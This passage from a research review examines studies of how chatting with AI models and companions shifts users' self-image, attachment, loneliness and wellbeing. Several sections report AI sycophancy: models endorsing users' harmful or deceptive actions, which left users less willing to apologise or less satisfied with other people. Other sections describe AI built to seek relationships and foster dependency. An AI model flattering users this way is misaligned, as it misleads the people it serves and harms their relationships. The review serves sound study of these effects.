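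Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 (72%) said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that most participants were unaware of becoming more like the AI. But the average shift was small, so many of those 33 may not have changed.

People who exchanged more messages with the AI moved closer to it (a correlation of .25). Participants could stop at any time after the first five minutes, so this may only mean that people who liked the AI both talked longer and came to see themselves as similar to it. Participants who started out further from the AI did not move significantly more than the others. This doesn't fit the version of the toy model in which each conversation closes a fixed share of the gap, but a sample of 92 could easily have been too small to detect the difference.

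### Alignment or a more flattering self-image

Every participant talked to the same AI, with the same default manner. Its personality scores are almost those of an ideal person, so anyone who came to see themselves slightly more favourably would have moved towards those scores, whatever the AI's manner.

The study's published averages, which combine the two topic groups, suggest that this happened. Self-ratings fell on all eight unflattering traits, by 3.8 points on average. "Cranky" went from 32 to 26 and "hot-tempered" from 29 to 23. The twelve flattering traits rose by only 1.1 points on average. On the study's distance scale, the falls in the unflattering traits add up to 0.31, while participants moved towards the AI by 0.25 in total. Not all of the 0.31 counts towards that total, because some people already rated themselves lower than the AI on these traits. But much of the apparent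 alignment could come from a general tendency to admit to fewer faults, perhaps because people feel less cranky after a pleasant chat.

The two explanations make different predictions for only four traits, those on which the AI's score was less flattering than the average participant's. If people were aligning with the AI, their ratings on these traits should have fallen, and if they were flattering themselves, the ratings should have risen. "Loyal" fell by 2.0 points and "affectionate" by 0.8, while "organized" rose by 0.6 and "generous" by 0.4. These average changes are too close to zero to favour either explanation.

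Li and colleagues partly answer the objection that ratings converge anyway when people answer twice. Both groups answered twice, but only the people who discussed personal topics moved significantly closer to the AI. This is a good reason to think noise can't explain the whole difference between the groups. It is not conclusive, because people who have just spent nine minutes thinking about themselves may answer more consistently than people who have been discussing an impersonal topic such as cats.

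The comparison between topics also doesn't show that the AI's personality mattered. The personal topics included what participants were most grateful for and an accomplishment they were particularly proud of. Writing about these in a diary might have improved their self-ratings just as much. To find out, researchers would need a group that answered the same questions without an AI.

The team also considered whether the AI had simply told people what they were like. They searched all 1,919 conversation turns and found the measured traits mentioned in fewer than 1%. That makes direct feedback a less likely explanation, but a search for words like "generous" would miss a remark such as "your sister is lucky to have you". Three participants had discussed a question about their most unusual personality trait, and leaving them out did not change the results.

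Li and colleagues also report that participants became more like one another, which worries them because millions of people talk to the same few models. In the personal-topic group, the average distance between two participants fell from 5.319 to 5.065, or about 1.3 points per slider. Their test treats the group's 1,035 pairs as independent evidence, but the pairs all come from the same 46 people. Each person belongs to 45 pairs, so one unusual participant who moved towards the middle would shrink 45 distances. The result is therefore much less certain than the reported significance (p < 0.001) implies. The test also left out the impersonal-topic group, so it can't separate the effect of the conversation from the convergence that Izuma and Kakinuma found without one.

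The paper describes the changes as "state-like, short-term shifts rather than enduring changes", though it says it is quite possible that they accumulate over repeated conversations. It also says that the results may not apply to AIs with other personalities, and that participants may have moved towards a general idea of what AI is like rather than GPT-4o in particular.

### Giving the AI different personalities

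A better test would randomly assign people to a cheerful AI or a cranky one. If those who talked to the cranky AI then rated themselves as crankier, that would be alignment. If both groups rated themselves as less cranky, that would be a general drift towards flattering answers. No published experiment seems to have both varied an AI's traits and measured users' self-ratings before and after the conversation.

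*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a conversation with an AI changes the user's personality. In three experiments with about 100 people each, every participant talked to two versions of an AI with contrasting personalities. The researchers measured participants' traits only once, so they couldn't tell whether those traits changed, but they did analyse the tone of participants' messages.

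| The two versions of the AI | How participants' messages differed |
|---|---|
| Anxious and calm | More negative (d = 0.50) and less positive (d = 0.29) with the anxious AI |
| Extraverted and introverted | No significant difference |
| A copy of the participant's personality and its opposite | Less negative (d = 0.51) and more positive (d = 0.28) with the copy |

In the third experiment, the copy also wrote more positively than the opposite version, so participants may again have been following the AI's tone. This is some evidence that people pick up an AI's manner while they talk to it, but weak evidence of anything more, since most people who receive a worried message will write back about worries. The extraversion experiment is the most relevant to a chatty companion, and there the AI's manner made no measurable difference. But the analysis only sorted messages into positive, negative,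 neutral and mixed, so it could have missed people becoming much more talkative without becoming more positive.

Participants also tended to feel closer to an AI that resembled them. In the third experiment, 64% preferred the copy of their own personality, which supports the idea that users may pick companions like themselves. *Bytes of a Feather* (2025), an experiment with 1,000 people, also gave an AI particular traits and opinions, but it studied how users perceived the AI.

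### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

One conversation can shift more than self-ratings. Constant agreement from an AI might make users less considerate, and researchers studying sycophancy have tested this over the short term. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or other harm. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how such agreement affects users.

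A preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments in detail. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI over eight rounds of messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI that took their side or to one that didn't. Participants then rated on 7-point scales how right they had been in the conflict and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

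People whose AI had taken their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. Judging from the margins of error, these differences are about d = 0.6 and d = 0.26, well above the shift in self-ratings that Li and colleagues found. In the other experiment, 804 people read about someone else's quarrel and an AI's response to it, then answered as if the quarrel were their own. The effects were larger (2.04 and 1.45 points), perhaps because people hold firmer views about quarrels they have lived through.

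The agreeable AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may be why its users were less inclined to apologise. Adjusting for participants' personalities and attitudes to AI hardly changed the results, so the effect does not seem to depend on a user being naive about AI or having a particular personality.

Neither of these experiments had a group that used no AI, so it is less clear which AI influenced participants. Some of the difference may have arisen because the other AI made them more willing to apologise. Participants also only stated their intentions, and nobody checked whether they later acted on them.

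Stanford (2026), in its summary of the research, reports that users became "less empathetic". The experiments tested people's reactions right after a single interaction, so they don't show whether anyone's character changed. A man who decides not to apologise to his brother this week may be as considerate as ever with everyone else. The results would matter more for agreeableness if he took every quarrel to the same AI. He might well do so, because participants trusted the agreeable AI more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

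### Acting on an AI's advice

A conversation could have longer-lasting effects if it led someone to act. In Hudson, Briley and colleagues' study, completing challenges predicted personality change, so it matters how often people do what an AI suggests.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. Even when the researchers' software rated the advice as high-stakes, over 60% said they had followed it.

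These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice, so discussing a problem raised the reported rate by only about 16 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues relied on self-reports and point out that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Some participants would also have acted without the advice. For example, a woman who had already been meaning to see a doctor about her knee could truthfully report following the AI's advice to see one.

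People also don't seem to follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which participants were less likely to take an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons.

Some features of AI companions might make their advice more persuasive. In a randomised comparison, 77.7% of participants followed GPT-4o's advice when it had access to their personal details and questionnaire answers, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The effect is small, but a companion that remembers months of conversation has far more information about its user. People whom the AI flattered more were also more likely to follow its advice. That finding comes from an exploratory analysis and may be a coincidence, or people who were enjoying the conversation may have been both more likely to be flattered and more likely to follow the advice.

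The study tracked well-being rather than personality, but it gives some idea of how long the effects of one conversation last. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the groups no longer differed, and well-being in both was roughly back where it had started. In terms of the toy model, the effect on mood had a short half-life. An action can have much longer-lasting consequences, for example if someone applies for a job on the AI's advice and gets it.

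## Randomised trials lasting days or weeks

A study of one conversation can't show whether small shifts add up, so several teams have run randomised trials in which people talk to an AI repeatedly over five days to six weeks. These trials measured mood, loneliness and attachment to the AI far more often than personality. Only one of the trials below gave people a Big Five questionnaire more than once, and the paper describing it includes no analysis of whether their scores changed.

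### Turning an AI's warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI tries to befriend its users. Their "relationship-seeking" AI jokes, talks about its feelings, claims to have had experiences and shows interest in getting to know the user.

The simplest way to make an AI behave like this is to instruct it in words, but users can talk it out of such instructions. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal activity. While a language model writes, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers. The team trained one more list, called a steering vector, to capture the difference between friendship-seeking replies and distant ones. They then added this vector to the model's own numbers:

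adjusted activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how friendly the AI is. At λ = 1 it is at its friendliest, at λ = 0 it behaves as it normally would, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. The team used Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download and modify. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the AI seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies still made sense.

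The main trial had 2,028 participants, chosen to represent the UK's adult population. Each was randomly assigned one of five settings of the dial and talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly varied whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the AI could remember earlier chats. Of those who started, 89% finished.

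Another 1,506 people talked to the AI once and answered the final questions a month later (87% finished). They came from the same pool of recruits, but the team did not assign people to the two studies at random, so comparing one chat with a month of chats gives weaker evidence than comparing settings of the dial.

### Enjoyment faded while attachment grew

After the first chat, people with a warm AI (λ above 0) rated it 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than people with a cold AI (λ below 0) rated theirs. By the twentieth chat the difference was 4 points, because people had grown tired of the warm AI and liked the cold one more than they had at first.

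People's mood was about 2.5 points higher after talking to a warm AI than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit also shrank over the month. In the toy model of Tom's evenings, every conversation gives the same small push. If the push comes from feeling good, it probably gets weaker with repetition, and the total would settle at a lower level than in the model.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with a warm AI were 6 points sadder when their conversations ended and felt 10 points better understood. They were also about 6 points more interested in having AI companionship in future. Sadness at parting rose over the month in every group, though mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. The feeling of being understood declined.

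The researchers measured behaviour as well as collecting self-reports, by letting participants spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. In the month-long trial 44% of participants did so, and the odds were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the AI only once.

Most measures of attachment peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5, and the friendliest setting put some people off. The team also had another AI score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and placed the typical 2025 model at about λ = 0.28. By that estimate, ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

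Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they became sadder about parting from the AI while enjoying it less. Some people would fit this pattern by chance, since both trends come from noisy weekly and daily ratings. Comparing the warm and cold AIs is more informative, and about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm AI instead of a cold one.

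It is less clear whether the effects built up. A month of daily chats with a warm AI had a detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship, while a single chat had no detectable effect a month later. But the daily users were questioned just after their chats ended, whereas any effect of the single chat had four weeks to wear off. The researchers would have had to question the daily users again a month after they stopped to tell whether the difference came from the number of chats or from how recent they were.

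### Effects on loneliness and wellbeing

Before and after the month, participants also filled in standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing. The estimated difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold AIs was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. Social health (loneliness and contact with friends and family) differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. These estimates rule out all but very small average effects of the AI's warmth over four weeks.

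After a month, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations didn't necessarily do harm, since people who had them for a month ended up about as well as those who had chatted once, while the politics group ended up slightly better. Discussing politics every day may be mildly good for people, but this is one of the comparisons that the team did not randomise.

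Comparing a warm AI with a cold one also can't show how either compares with using no AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group that didn't talk to a chatbot. The researchers recruited 183 paid participants online and randomly assigned them to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and completed the task on an average of 6.6 days a week. Fifteen per cent dropped out.

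Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the two groups at any point, but with only 155 people left at the end, the trial was probably too small to detect effects below about d = 0.45. After one and two weeks, the Replika users had a stronger wish for company and support than the other group (1.95 against 1.46 on a 5-point scale after the first week), but this difference had disappeared by the end. The app may have made them want more conversation or left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

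Some Replika users believed that the app had affected their relationships with family and friends, mostly for the better. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects. Guingrich and Graziano treat this as a sign of how chatbots influence people's social lives, but some participants may give higher answers to any question of this kind. People who attributed humanlike qualities to the word games also tended to report that the games had affected their relationships, and users who saw Replika as humanlike did not score differently on the social health questionnaire.

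Other experiments had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief was temporary, which is compatible with there being no difference after three weeks of Replika. In another experiment, people who texted daily with a randomly chosen human peer became less lonely than people who texted with a chatbot. The human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have helped.

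The review also describes a six-week trial of an AI companion designed to improve wellbeing. College students given the app ended up with better emotional and general wellbeing than students who weren't. This is one of the few positive results from trials lasting several weeks. The comparison students had no substitute activity, so part of the benefit could be a placebo effect.

### Why heavy use and worse outcomes went together

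*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). They asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

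The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on them. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The team randomly assigned each person a voice and a type of conversation, but participants chose how many minutes to spend, so the second result doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. Suppose Priya's boyfriend leaves her in the second week. She starts talking to the chatbot for an hour every night and ends the month lonelier than she began. In the data she is a heavy user who got worse, but the break-up caused both the use and the loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start wouldn't help, because she wasn't lonely then.

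The chatbot may also have made some heavy users lonelier. The data fit either explanation, or both. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot, for example by asking one group to talk to it for five minutes a day and another for an hour.

The lack of any effect from the assigned conditions also doesn't show that chatbot use has no effect on loneliness, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot. If a month of chatting had made all nine groups slightly lonelier, or slightly less lonely, they would still have looked alike.

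### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI that always agrees makes other people seem disappointing. The three-week trial randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Participants assigned an AI had four conversations a week with it about personal dilemmas.

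The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship or keep neglecting sleep. All three AIs were versions of GPT-4o and had no memory of earlier conversations. About 84% of participants in the AI groups completed all twelve sessions, and 90% of the group without AI answered both of its questionnaires.

By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale, d = 0.20), though they spent just as much time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people they knew, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends and relatives seemed worse in comparison with an AI that understood everything immediately.

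This is some of the best evidence that weeks of AI conversation can change how people feel about their lives outside it. However, satisfaction was one of the trial's exploratory measures, and the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.15 standard deviations either way. The neutral AI was also unusual, because a second step removed the approving language GPT-4o tends to produce. Since the comparison is between two AIs, the sycophantic one may have lowered people's satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it.

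The theory that users lose practice with people depends on their seeing others less, which they didn't do during the three-week trial. If they kept finding their friends slightly less satisfying, they might later start turning down invitations, but the trial was too short to show whether they would.

The trial provides little evidence that constant agreement makes people inconsiderate. Intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to accept that you might be wrong, was almost the same with the sycophantic AI as with the neutral one (d = 0.01). In another experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less.

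That seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people were less willing to make amends after an AI took their side. But both results could be right, because the two teams asked about different things and only Ibrahim and colleagues used a strictly neutral AI for comparison.

### What came with repetition

Companies increasingly let chatbots remember their users, which might make the chatbots more influential. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this over five days with 992 people. Each day, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes getting advice about their relationships, such as how to set boundaries or plan a difficult conversation.

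Roughly a third of the participants had an AI with no information about them. A second group's AI had a memory of the previous days' chats, and the last group's AI had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. Just under 10% of those who began the first session dropped out.

Most of the changes occurred in all three groups. Day by day, people felt closer to the AI, found it more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. They also came to think it more acceptable for people in general to confide in AI or be friends with it. Personalisation did not significantly affect how close people felt to the AI. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, too, an AI's memory of earlier chats had little effect on attachment or wellbeing.

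The groups differed in few ways, but one was how comfortable people felt asking friends and experts for advice. After five days, this comfort had fallen among people whose AI knew nothing about them or remembered only their chats, but not among people whose AI had the questionnaire summary. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI with such a summary seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results.

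All three groups in the trial used AI, so the changes they had in common are hard to interpret. Participants may have grown closer to the AI because they talked to it every day. They may also have got used to the questions, or sensed that the researchers expected closeness to grow because they asked about it daily. The team designed the trial to detect differences between groups of d = 0.30 or more. It could easily have missed a real difference of 0.1, which is about the size of the change from a decade of ageing.

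### How participants saw themselves

A few of the trials included questions about self-concept. Ibrahim and colleagues thought weeks of praise might inflate people's opinions of themselves. When participants compared themselves with the average person, those who used the sycophantic AI did not rate themselves significantly more favourably than those who used the neutral AI (d = 0.06). They were slightly more inclined to rate themselves above people in their lives (d = 0.11), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

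Akbulut and colleagues asked participants before and after the five days whether they could rely on their own abilities and solve most problems alone. The three groups' answers did not differ significantly at the end. Guingrich and Graziano asked about self-esteem, sociability and social competence on the first and last days. These measures overlap with neuroticism and extraversion, but the researchers had not planned to test them as outcomes. The data are public, so another team could check these measures.

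These trials neither confirm nor refute that the small shift in self-ratings that Li and colleagues found after nine minutes grows with repetition. Nobody in them rated themselves on the same list of traits as the AI, and broad questions about whether someone is better than average could miss a drift towards the AI's manner.

### The missing personality test

None of these trials compares changes in Big Five scores between people who used AI and people who didn't.

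| Trial | Time with the AI | Randomised group without AI | Big Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day for 4 weeks | No | Not a main outcome |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5–10 minutes every weekday for 4 weeks | No | No result reported |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | Yes | Agreeableness, only to see whether it altered the effects |
| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 10 minutes a day for 3 weeks | Yes, word games | First day only |
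| Akbulut and colleagues | 15–20 minutes a day for 5 days | No | Before the trial only |

Two of the trials began with a personality test. Guingrich and Graziano gave participants a ten-item test on the first day but did not repeat it on the last. Akbulut and colleagues tested the Big Five and, for one group, gave the AI the results in plain words, such as that the user often worries. They did not test whether five days with an AI that had this description changed how participants described themselves.

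Kirk and colleagues' trial may be the biggest missed opportunity, because it did not include a measure of users' personalities. The researchers varied how much personality, humour and emotion the AI displayed, which is close to what a test of the imitation theory needs. With about 2,000 people, they could measure differences in emotional health to within 0.05 standard deviations. A personality questionnaire at the start and end might have been nearly as precise, and would have shown whether people with a warm AI came to see themselves as warmer or more outgoing.

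In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to an AI once a week for four weeks and take a ten-item Big Five personality test before every chat. They randomly assigned each person to one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since each test came a week after the previous chat, any passing mood from that chat should have been gone.

However, the study was about persuasion, and its conversations were very different from those with a companion. Participants argued about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with an AI instructed to point out fallacies in their arguments. Everyone talked to an AI, so any change in scores over the four weeks could have come from the AI or simply from answering the same questions again. The test has only two statements for each trait, so it measures personality only roughly. Of the 2,644 people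 who registered, fewer than a third finished and passed the quality checks.

The data could still be used to compare the models' effects. If people assigned to one model ended up with different trait scores from people assigned to another, the models would be a likely cause. Carrillo and colleagues have published the full data set, so anyone can check for a difference, though one would be surprising after so few chats.

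Participants in all of these trials also spent little time with the AI. Ten minutes a day for three weeks comes to three and a half hours, and the daily chats in Kirk and colleagues' trial add up to less than that. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening exceeds both totals in four days. The participants were paid to take part and mostly hadn't sought out a companion, so they may have cared less about the AI than people who choose one. A finding of no personality change after so little use would be weak evidence about people who have confided in the same companion for a year.

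### Outcomes from mood to trait

The table starts with passing states and ends with lasting traits. Kirk and colleagues' point scales go up to 100, and "warm" and "cold" refer to the settings of their dial.

| Outcome | Result | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a chat | 2.5 points better with a warm AI than a cold one, shrinking over the month | Kirk and colleagues |
| Finding the AI engaging | Warm AI ahead by 11 points at first, 4 by the twentieth chat | Kirk and colleagues |
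| Loneliness after three weeks | No significant difference between Replika and word games | Guingrich and Graziano |
| Emotional health after a month | No difference between warm and cold AI | Kirk and colleagues |
| Satisfaction with social contact | Lower with a sycophantic AI than a neutral one (d = 0.20) | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Sadness when chats end | 6 points higher with a warm AI than a cold one | Kirk and colleagues |
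| Preference for advice from close people over AI | Weaker with a sycophantic AI than a neutral one (d = 0.19) | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference between sycophantic and neutral AI | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | No significant difference between personalised and ordinary AI | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference between sycophantic and neutral AI | Ibrahim and colleagues |
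| Big Five traits | Measured four times, change not analysed | Carrillo and colleagues |

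## Surveys and interviews with people who use AI companions

People who already have an AI companion spend much more time with it than participants in the trials did. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analysed a survey of 467 such people in the US and UK. They spent about 5.5 hours a week with AI on average, which is more than participants in the Replika trial spent over its full three weeks. They had had their companion for about 19 months on average. Three quarters named a general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion, and a fifth used a dedicated app.

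If AI changes personality, the change should be easiest to see in people like these. Short of a trial, the most useful study would measure their Big Five traits and AI use several times over a few years, but no published study seems to have done this. The nearest is a study of 326 undergraduates in Pakistan, who were surveyed three times in an academic year. Ynetnews' *People using ChatGPT more may be less conscientious, study finds* reports that heavier users tended to be less conscientious. But *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes what appears to be the same study, and in its account the first round covered personality, the second AI use and the third academic outcomes. The researchers seem to have measured personality only once, so they could not tell whether it changed.

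### Who forms a bond with an AI

People with certain personalities may be more drawn to AI companions than others. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes a survey of 103 people in China who used companion apps such as Doubao and Xingye. Users who scored higher on neuroticism felt closer to their companion, and so did those who scored higher on openness. The researchers also interviewed eight users, one of whom said, "He's always there, no matter what mood I'm in." People high in openness seemed to treat the conversations more as play.

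Ireland, in *Human relationships reaching out to AI*, found that among 324 psychology students at the University of New Hampshire, those who used AI more for company were slightly less conscientious, but no more or less neurotic. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* found that more neurotic medical students in China used AI tools less often.

| People surveyed | What the survey measured | Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | Openness |
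|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 companion users in China | Closeness to the companion | Higher | No link reported | Higher |
| 324 US students | Use of AI for company | No link (r = .00) | Lower (r = −.11) | Lower, but not clearly (r = −.09) |
| Medical students in China | How often they used AI tools | Lower | No link | No link |

These results don't necessarily conflict, because an anxious student may avoid AI for coursework and still rely heavily on an AI companion once she has one. The results do suggest there is no single type of AI user. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* looked at loneliness and attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry that other people don't really love you. Dolan (2025), in *Most people rarely use AI*, reports that people with "dark" traits, such as narcissism, use AI more than other people do.

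None of these surveys can show that AI changed anyone's personality. Among the US students, for example, relying on a chatbot might have made some less organised, which would explain the link with lower conscientiousness. But disorganised students may have more free time to chat, or a miserable term may have led some students both to neglect their work and to look for company. A survey that questions each person only once would find the same correlation in all three cases. The Next Web's *Narcissism, Machiavellianism, and the people who lean hardest on AI* makes the same point about a survey that linked narcissism to problematic AI use.

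The correlation is also small. A student whose companion use was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.11 standard deviations below average on conscientiousness. Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would be equivalent to changing about one in twelve questionnaire answers by one step.

Matthews and Bliuc (2026), in *Personality, identity, and Artificial Intelligence*, note that research on new AI-related traits, such as trust in AI, also relies mostly on one-off surveys. They call for studies that follow children and adults over time.

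### A year on Character.AI

The longest study of companion users so far, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personas. About a year later, 439 of them answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots.

The researchers measured three aspects of chatbot use: its intensity, how far people used chatbots for company, and how openly they confided in them. The intensity measure included daily chatting time and whether users would be sorry to lose their chatbots. For wellbeing, participants rated six statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", from 1 to 7. In the follow-up survey, the researchers also asked how much time participants had spent with other people in person over the past week.

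Heavy use tended to persist. People who used the platform more intensely at the start also relied on chatbots more for company and confided in them more a year later, even after the analysis controlled for their initial levels of both. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described the relationship as some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some people who start chatting for fun may therefore come to see the chatbot as a companion without having sought one.

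Zhang and colleagues then tested whether chatbots lower wellbeing by taking time away from other people. In simplified form, their model was:

later wellbeing = a × earlier wellbeing + b × later chatbot use + c × earlier chatbot use + d × time with people + background characteristics

The background characteristics were age, gender, relationship status and how long the person had used the platform. People one standard deviation above average in intensity at follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each additional standard deviation of time with others went with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two (−0.17 × 0.14) gives about −0.02 for the path through human contact. The results for company and for confiding were almost the same.

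In the paper's figures, reduced contact with people explains only about 30% of the small link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, although the abstract describes the link as "mainly explained by" it. After the model accounts for time with people, a link of −0.06 remains, more than twice the size of the path through human contact. The remaining link fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.074), which doesn't mean that it is zero.

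The order of events is also less clear than in most year-long studies. Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link to wellbeing a year later. The path connects chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at follow-up, all measured in the same survey. Someone who lost touch with her friends during the year might have become unhappy and turned to Character.AI as a result. Because the first survey didn't ask about time with people, the study can't show whether heavy users had begun spending less time with others or had always spent little.

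An experiment provides better evidence that AI can displace human contact. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and saw more people than the one-day group, though most participants used ChatGPT for work and other practical tasks.

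### The 63% who did not come back

Zhang and colleagues lost 743 of their 1,182 participants. About 700 of those had left Prolific, the recruitment website, so the study itself probably wasn't why most of them dropped out. But the participants who returned had used chatbots less intensely at the start and had lower wellbeing than those who dropped out.

Dropout could distort the results. One heavy user might meet a new partner, become happier and stop filling in surveys for money, while another becomes lonelier and keeps filling them in. Only the second would remain in the data, so heavy use would look worse than it was. If people dropped out because their wellbeing had collapsed, heavy use would look better than it was.

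To reduce this bias, the team used a Heckman correction. They used each person's first answers and the number of tasks they had previously completed on Prolific to estimate their chance of returning, then added a term based on that chance to the main model. The correction is only as good as those estimates, and it can't fully account for events after the first survey, such as a new partner or a breakdown.

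Dropout also makes the simple averages misleading, because the people who returned for the second survey had been less happy from the start than those who dropped out. Satisfaction with life averaged 4.99 in the first survey, which includes everyone who took part, and 4.41 in the second.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure personality traits. Their closest measure was time spent with people, which is part of extraversion, but one answer about one week at the end of the study can't show a change. The study gives some support to the first step of the theory that users lose practice with other people, but it doesn't test whether they become less sociable as a result.

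### Loneliness and chatbot use, four months apart

More frequent surveys give a better idea of which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults over a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the four surveys were four months apart and that 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all of them. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported using chatbots socially, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

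Folk and Dunn found effects in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness, but the results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social use of chatbots had increased tended to feel more isolated four months later. When they used a broader, more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected tended to use chatbots more later on, but increased chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

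The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is somewhat stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Answers to a single question vary more from one occasion to the next than scores based on several questions, and may reflect a bad week. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

They also asked about events such as moving house and breaking up with a partner, which could cause both loneliness and heavy chatbot use. After a break-up, people tended to have weaker social connection, but they didn't tend to use chatbots more. This is some evidence that break-ups like Priya's don't explain the whole link, though someone could turn to a chatbot after a break-up and stop within four months.

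What people use AI for may matter too. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. Asking ChatGPT questions and seeking its advice were indirectly linked to lower wellbeing through greater loneliness.

Someone who has felt isolated for a year will probably agree more with statements about sadness and worry, and so score higher on neuroticism, although loneliness is not itself one of the Big Five traits. Their score could fall again once they made new friends, as it could after therapy lifted a low mood, without the trait having changed.

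### Five weeks of confiding in a chatbot

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez et al., 2025), Microsoft researchers and their colleagues had 89 people talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about matters such as stress and relationships, and compared them with 60 people who used AI and the internet as they normally did. The researchers balanced the groups for gender, mental health conditions and previous AI use. A quarter of the participants dropped out during the five weeks.

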